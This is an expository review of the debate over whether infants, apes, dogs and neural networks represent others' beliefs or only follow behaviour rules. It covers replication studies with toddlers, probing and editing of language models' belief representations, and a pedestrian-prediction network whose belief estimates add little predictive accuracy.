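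The argument is general because nobody can observe a belief, so an observer has to infer it from cues it can observe. Let *c* be the cues, *f*(*c*) the belief the observer infers from them, *d* the agent's desire, and *g* the step from belief and desire to a forecast. A behaviour rule *h* can then skip the belief:

*h*(*c*, *d*) = *g*(*f*(*c*), *d*)

The two sides give the same prediction for every combination of cues and desires, so scoring predictions cannot distinguish them. As Povinelli and Vonk put it, "Control will chase control with no end in sight", because better controls only add cues, and *h* can include those too.

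Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman applied the objection to infants in 2005. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* describes the kind of rule critics have in mind, which is that people look for an object where they last saw it, even if it is no longer there. Anyone who has learned this rule will predict that Sally will look in the basket.

Heyes, in *False belief in infancy* (2014), argues that infants may not even need rules about people. In the first experiment of this kind, by Onishi and Baillargeon, fifteen-month-olds saw a woman reach towards a green box three times. The toy inside then moved to a yellow box while she was away. The infants looked longer when she reached for the yellow box than for the green one, apparently because they expected her to believe that the toy was still in the green box. But a reach towards yellow was also less familiar to them. When the toy moved to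 the yellow box in her presence, infants looked longer at a reach towards green. Heyes suggests that seeing the toy move towards yellow had made movement in that direction familiar, and that in the false-belief version the woman's sudden return could have disrupted the infants' memory of the toy's movement. Heyes reviews more than twenty infant experiments and finds that explanations like these fit all the results as well as false-belief explanations do.

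A machine's surprise can also come from unfamiliar shapes and movements, so Gandhi and colleagues made the surprising endings in their benchmark resemble the familiarisation videos.

Aru, Labash and colleagues (2023) made a corresponding argument about deep learning in *Mind the gap*, that shortcuts could explain many of the networks' apparent successes because the tasks were too narrow to rule them out. They recommended more open-ended environments and closer study of what networks represent internally. Earlier results give some support to their argument. A motion heuristic that did not represent beliefs matched people's ratings of the hungry student's beliefs almost as well as BToM did. ToMnet may have coped with swaps the agent could not see, even without training on swaps, by giving more weight to nearby cells.

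Training makes shortcuts likely because it rewards a network for accurate forecasts on the training examples, and *h* earns the same reward as *f* and *g* together. But even if a rule could in principle match every forecast, the network may not have learned it. A network that learned *h* from a limited set of cues and desires may predict incorrectly when a test combines them in new ways, whereas one that learned *f* and *g* separately could combine a new belief with a familiar desire.

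### One belief or many rules

Defenders of mind-reading in animals reply that attributing a belief is simpler than learning a separate rule for every case. Suppose a person can learn where a key is in six ways, such as seeing it, hearing it drop or reading a note, and can act on that knowledge in five ways, such as going to the key, pointing to it or telling a friend. An observer that links every cue directly to every action needs 6 × 5 = 30 rules, while one that first infers "she knows where the key is" needs only 6 + 5 = 11. A seventh way of learning the key's location would add five rules for the first observer and one for the second.

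Povinelli and Vonk reply that this argument compares mind-reading with the wrong alternative. Chimpanzees surely form general categories of behaviour. A chimpanzee that sees a bristling, pursed-lipped male can recognise a threat display and expect a charge, without having to learn about each such male separately. These categories also link many cues to many actions, so they are as economical as mental states. A chimpanzee has to recognise the behaviour before it can attribute a mental state, so the mentalistic account needs both the category and the mental state, which makes it less economical on this count.

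This answer works well for categories whose members look alike, such as different ways of facing food. It works less well for seeing a key, hearing it drop and reading a note about it, which have little in common except that the person ends up knowing where the key is. An observer that grouped all of these together and correctly combined the group with any desire would have something that functioned as a concept of knowledge. Povinelli and Vonk accept that evidence of this kind is conceivable, but they claim that the chimpanzee evidence available in 2003 could be explained without such a concept.

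In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett argued that having beliefs just is being something whose behaviour others can predict reliably, and in great variety, by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He meant this as an account of agents, but it also applies to observers. Suppose we can reliably predict what a child will say, do and find funny by assuming she thinks that Sally thinks the chocolate is in the basket. On this view, the child has that thought about Sally, and there is no further fact about whether she really has it or only follows an extremely good set of rules.

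Heyes considers a similar reply, that her account and the false-belief account describe the same ability in different words. She objects that a definition of theory of mind loose enough to allow this would include every animal that gets used to a repeated stimulus. Dennett's condition is stricter, because it requires success across a great variety of situations. An infant that looks longer at an unfamiliar reach does not meet it, and neither does a network that has passed one kind of swap test. One good score is therefore weak evidence, even for someone who thinks theory of mind is nothing more than successful prediction. Both sides need to know how wide a range of situations the observer can predict, so they disagree less about practice than about philosophy.

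### Replications with toddlers

Some of the infant results in this dispute have not held up. One of the most influential came from Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), who tracked two-year-olds' eyes to see where they expected a woman to reach. A puppet put a ball into one of two boxes while she watched from behind a panel with a window above each box. The windows lit up, and she reached through the one above the ball. After two such trials, the children saw one of two test films:

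- In the first film, the puppet put the ball in the left box and then moved it to the right one while the woman watched. She turned away, and the puppet took the ball out of the scene.
- In the second film, the puppet put the ball in the left box and the woman turned away. The puppet then moved the ball to the right box before taking it out of the scene.

The woman should reach to the right in the first film and to the left in the second. A child who always looked at the ball's last hiding place would look right both times, and one who always looked at its first hiding place would look left both times. Looking at the ball's real location would not work either, since the ball had gone. Most of the twenty children in the analysis looked at the correct side. Heyes pointed out that the noise that made the woman turn round might also have distracted the children. If they missed what happened next,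 they would have last seen the ball where she did.

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest (*A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*). Two of the original researchers took part, and the team used the original films with one change of sound. They excluded 70 children for procedural errors, inattention or not looking at either side in time. Of the other 90, only 49 (54%) looked to the correct side in the second practice trial, in which the woman knew where the ball was, compared with 20 of 31 (65%) in the original study. As in that study, the main analysis included only children who had passed this trial. Of these 49 children, 22 looked to the correct side in the test film, no better than chance.

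This result doesn't favour behaviour rules over beliefs, because a child using either would have done better than chance. About half the children did not predict the woman's action even when no false belief was involved. Kampis and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably prompt toddlers to predict actions, so it cannot show whether they understand false beliefs. Researchers have also used versions of the method with apes and monkeys, so the same doubts apply to some of the animal evidence.

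Looking-time findings have also failed to replicate. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) tried to build on earlier violation-of-expectation results with eighteen-month-olds but could not reproduce them. The infants' looking times were consistent with having no clear prediction about someone with a false belief. They may have tracked whether the person knew something without representing what she wrongly believed.

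Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested the simpler distinction between knowledge and ignorance. They recorded where 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months looked in anticipation of an agent's action. The adults looked differently depending on whether the agent was knowledgeable or ignorant. Toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated goal-directed actions, but those in the main study did not show the predicted difference between knowledgeable and ignorant agents. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether toddlers lack the ability to make this distinction or the task failed to bring it out.

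All these replications concern spontaneous looking, and leave the finding that four-year-olds tend to pass the spoken Sally-Anne test untouched.

### Cues known only from one's own experience

Heyes agrees with Povinelli and Vonk on how to resolve the stalemate. The experimenter should use a cue that the observer has never seen affect anyone else's behaviour, so that the observer cannot have learned a rule about it. Povinelli and Vonk suggest letting a chimpanzee put two buckets over her head, one red and one blue. She learns that she can see through the blue one but not the red one. She then has to beg for food from one of two people, each with one of the buckets over their head. If she prefers the person in the blue bucket, she has probably used her own experience to work out who can see her. The colours have to be arbitrary, and she must not have watched other people wearing the buckets.

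Heyes proposes a similar test for infants, using coloured visors, and finds a study by Senju and colleagues (2011) promising. In that study, some eighteen-month-olds tried on an opaque blindfold and others tried a trick blindfold that looked the same but was see-through. The infants then watched a woman put on such a blindfold before a puppet removed a toy. Those who had tried the opaque one looked towards the box where she had last seen the toy. Those who had tried the trick one showed no preference, as expected if they thought she had seen the puppet remove the toy. But Heyes notes that the opaque blindfold may have distracted the first group more, so that they missed the toy's removal. Most homes also contain both thick and thin fabrics, and the experimenters sometimes held the blindfolds well away from the infants' faces, so the infants may have recognised a familiar kind of obstacle.

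Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, review studies of whether animals use their own experience of a barrier to work out what others can see. In one study, chimpanzees did not take a person's mask into account when following her gaze, but they did prefer to steal food from under a lid that was opaque from her side. The apes in Kano et al.'s experiment also used their own experience of a barrier to anticipate where an actor would mistakenly search. Lonardo and colleagues tested 92 pet dogs with two tunnels of different colours, one containing a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. In the first experiment, 23 of 32 dogs went first to the tunnel with the transparent screen when they wanted to see what the experimenter was doing, so they had learned the difference. But they were no more likely to follow her gaze through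 the transparent screen than through the opaque one. In a second task, the dogs did not prefer to steal the treat that the opaque screen hid from her.

The dogs' results show that the test can distinguish knowing about a barrier from applying that knowledge to someone else. But an animal could still pass by using a more abstract rule about behaviour. The chimpanzee may have noticed that she could not respond to things while wearing the red bucket, and from her own experience expect that others wearing it will not respond either. This explanation is less simple if she also knows, for instance, that the person in the red bucket will not know which cup now holds the food.

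This test would not work on ToMnet, which never acts in the grid and so has no experience of its own to use. A machine version would need an observer with a camera. The observer might learn that blue glass blocks its own view and red glass doesn't, and then predict what agents standing behind each will do. A weaker version only leaves some cues out of training. For example, an observer might learn about agents that turn their backs and then have to predict what a blindfolded agent will do. Even this version is hard to run on large language models, because their training text describes nearly every ordinary way of seeing, hearing and being misled.

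### Reading a character's beliefs from a language model

Unlike an infant's brain, an artificial network is open to complete inspection. Researchers can record all its internal activity as it reads a story and look for something that corresponds to a character's belief. The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that they train on the recorded activity:

P(the belief is true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *x* + *b*)))

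Here *x* is a list of numbers recorded from one part of the network, and the probe learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled stories. If the probe then works on new stories, that part of the network contains information about the belief in an accessible form.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. They trained probes on the models' attention heads, the parts that move information from one word to another. The probes could decode what the main character believed separately from what the reader knew to be true, a distinction that an observer predicting from the real world alone would not need. When the researchers reworded the prompt, the information about what was true stayed fairly stable, but that about the character's belief changed, even when the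 rewording should have made no difference. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes can also separate combinations of true and false beliefs in models that process video and text.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. If a character is always absent when she has a false belief, a probe for "her belief is false" may detect only her absence. Or the network may compute the belief but predict her action without using it. This is a real possibility, since Llama-3.1-8B answered nearly all the belief questions in SimpleToM correctly but predicted most of the actions incorrectly.

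Changing the models' internal activity provides better evidence. Zhu and colleagues also manipulated the belief representations and found large changes in the models' scores on theory-of-mind questions, so the representations affected the answers. But damage to any important part of a model can change its scores, so a stricter test requires predicting which new answer an edit will produce.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) comes closer to this. In its stories, two characters each change the state of an object and may or may not be able to see each other. Most smaller models did the task inconsistently, so the researchers analysed models such as Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered over 80% of the questions correctly whether or not the characters could see each other. The researchers propose that the model keeps track of which character goes with which object and state,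 and "looks back" to retrieve the right state when a question requires it. To test this, they changed the words for the objects or their states in a story, recorded the model's activity at those words, and copied it into the model's processing of the original story. The copied activity led the model to give the answer their account predicted.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* argues that models store the content of a belief and the real state of affairs in the same kind of slot but access the two differently. It also finds that beliefs about beliefs reuse this slot. The argument from economy would lead us to expect this reuse if models had a general belief variable, while a separate rule for every situation would not require it.

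None of these edits refutes the view that the network uses only behaviour rules, because a defender of that view can say the network has stored only what each character last saw. But if that record changes when the character learns something, differs from the network's record of the world and combines with her desires to produce forecasts, there is little to distinguish it from an estimate of her belief.

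### Pedestrians with false beliefs

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) objects that most tests treat the observer as a spectator, although people also use their causal understanding of minds to plan how to change what others think. To do that, an observer has to know what the agent would do if she believed something else. Doering and colleagues designed Structured Machine Theory of Mind, their network for watching pedestrians, to answer this kind of question.

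The 24 destinations on their map serve six activities, such as eating, studying and exercising, with four destinations for each. A simulated pedestrian first picks an activity, then a destination for it, leaving out any it believes are closed. For example, if its chances of choosing the four places to eat are normally 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and it thinks the first is closed, the chances become 0%, 50%, 33% and 17%. It then takes nearly the shortest path. All the destinations are in fact open, so every belief that one is closed is false.

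The network estimates the pedestrian's preferences from ten past walks. To estimate its beliefs, it also looks at five recent walks, because a sudden lack of visits to a favourite café suggests that the pedestrian thinks the café is closed. In the simulation, preferences never change. Real people's do, and their walks alone may not show whether they have gone off a café or wrongly think it has shut. The network predicts the destination from these estimates and the current walk, and its training minimises three errors together:

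L = L_destination + L_preferences + 5 L_beliefs

The Bayesian observer with which Doering and colleagues compared the network roughly matched it halfway through a walk and far outdid it by the end. Its prior is how often the pedestrian has visited each destination. It then updates this at every step, using a softmax rule in which steps that end closer to the goal are more probable:

P(next place | current place, goal) ∝ exp(−β × distance from the next place to the goal)

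Doering and colleagues call this observer, the study's best predictor of completed walks, "BToM (Informed)". Unlike Baker and colleagues' BToM, it has no variable for beliefs.

The network's estimates of beliefs did poorly on F1, a standard measure that combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the network's "closed" labels that match what the pedestrian believes. *Recall* is the share of the places the pedestrian believes are closed that the network labels as closed.

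F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a pedestrian thinks four places are closed, and the network names eight and gets two right, precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.33. The network's F1 on the validation data was also 0.33, having fallen from 0.40 early in training as the network got better at predicting destinations. On the test data, its F1 was 0.39. Pedestrians in the test data believed 13.5% of the places were closed, so an observer that called every place closed would have scored 0.24.

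In another version of the simulation, pedestrians believed nearly 30% of places to be closed, and F1 rose to 0.52. Doering and colleagues infer from this that the low score came largely from a shortage of examples. But calling every place closed would score 0.46 in that version, so the network's lead over this strategy shrank from 0.15 to 0.06.

### The same accuracy without beliefs

Doering and colleagues also trained a version of the network without its belief estimates or the recent walks they were based on. For both familiar and new pedestrians, its accuracy in predicting destinations stayed within one percentage point of the full network's, and was slightly higher at some points of the walk. Removing the preference estimates instead of the belief estimates made the predictions much worse.

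Two observers can get the same score even if one has an explicit estimate of each belief and the other has none. We therefore cannot infer from the full network's accuracy that it understood the pedestrians' beliefs, since the other network did equally well without representing them separately.

This is because beliefs seldom matter on this map. A false belief that the gym is closed doesn't affect a walk to the library. When a false belief does change the destination, the path soon reveals the new one. Suppose false beliefs affect one walk in ten, and knowing them would raise accuracy on those walks from 30% to 50%. Overall accuracy would then rise by only two percentage points, and by less if the observer's estimates of the beliefs were as unreliable as this network's. Doering and colleagues say that the belief estimates are meant to make edits possible, and do not expect them to add much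 accuracy.

A prediction test could be more sensitive if it scored only the walks on which the two observers should disagree. For instance, a pedestrian who has avoided a café for a week might read a notice that it is open. Its next walk might then change, even though its past walks would be the same with or without the notice. The simulation doesn't include changes like this, because each pedestrian's beliefs are fixed for the whole walk. The researchers tested the full network on new combinations of false beliefs, where it did better than a network that could use its embeddings freely. But they report results for the version without beliefs only on familiar combinations.

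Even that advantage is uncertain, because in a separate comparison with five training runs per network, the network that could use its embeddings freely was more accurate on familiar combinations (25.3% against 19.6%).

### Editing the pedestrians' beliefs and desires

The full network's advantage is that users can edit its estimates, and editing desires worked well. Halfway through a walk, the researchers replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with those typical of a different activity, such as eating instead of attending class. The predicted probability of destinations for the new activity rose by about 15 percentage points when the replacement preferences were averages of the network's own estimates, and by about 34 when the researchers set all the preferences by hand. The shift was in the right direction for nearly every pair of activities.

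Editing beliefs had a much smaller effect. The researchers took walks to one of a pedestrian's three favourite places, changed the belief about that place from open to closed, and set the alternatives for the same activity to open. The probability of the original destination fell by 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. In the simulation, a pedestrian never sets out for a place it believes to be closed, so an observer that had learned this rule would have lowered the probability to zero. The alternatives gained only about half a percentage point. When the researchers treated each pedestrian's walks as a single observation, the fall was still clear for new pedestrians (*p* = 0.0006) but borderline for familiar ones (*p* = 0.052).

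Two other checks suggest that the network's forecasts depend little on its belief estimates. Setting every belief to "open" barely changed the forecasts (an average divergence of 0.024, where 0 means no change), and shuffling the beliefs among pedestrians changed them even less (0.002).

These edits show how the network responds to a change in its own estimates. To test whether a pedestrian with that belief or desire would do what the network now predicts, Doering and colleagues made the same edit in the simulator, let the pedestrian choose again, and compared its choice with the new prediction. The table shows how often the two agreed at the halfway point, in percent. Guessing blindly among the 24 destinations would be right 4% of the time with one guess and 21% with five.

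| False beliefs in the simulation | Pedestrians | Edit | First choice agrees | Among the network's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Familiar | Belief | 8.9 | 37.2 |
| Few | Familiar | Desire | 9.0 | 33.4 |
| Few | New | Belief | 8.2 | 35.1 |
| Few | New | Desire | 9.5 | 36.0 |
| Many | Familiar | Belief | 6.4 | 34.7 |
| Many | Familiar | Desire | 18.1 | 43.3 |
| Many | New | Belief | 7.7 | 36.8 |
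| Many | New | Desire | 21.5 | 47.2 |

The top-five agreement is better than chance in every row. But a change of belief leaves the pedestrian's activity the same, with three other places to choose from. An observer who knew the activity and guessed among the three would be right about a third of the time, while the network's first choice was right in less than a tenth of these cases. Where false beliefs were few, marking the destination as closed did not lower the average probability the network gave it, which rose by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points across 2,400 cases for each group of pedestrians. The earlier, more favourable result came only from walks to favourite places.

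In a last test, the researchers changed the pedestrian's belief or desire in the simulator, rather than the network's estimates of them. They then generated a new walk and showed the network the first half. Its first choice of destination was right in 10% to 18% of cases, and the right destination was among its top five in 46% to 59%. This was an ordinary prediction task, because the network could now see evidence of the change in the walk. In the simulation with few false beliefs, it did better after changes of belief than after changes of desire. It could recognise where a pedestrian with a new belief was going from the pedestrian's walk, but it mostly failed to work out the destination from the belief.
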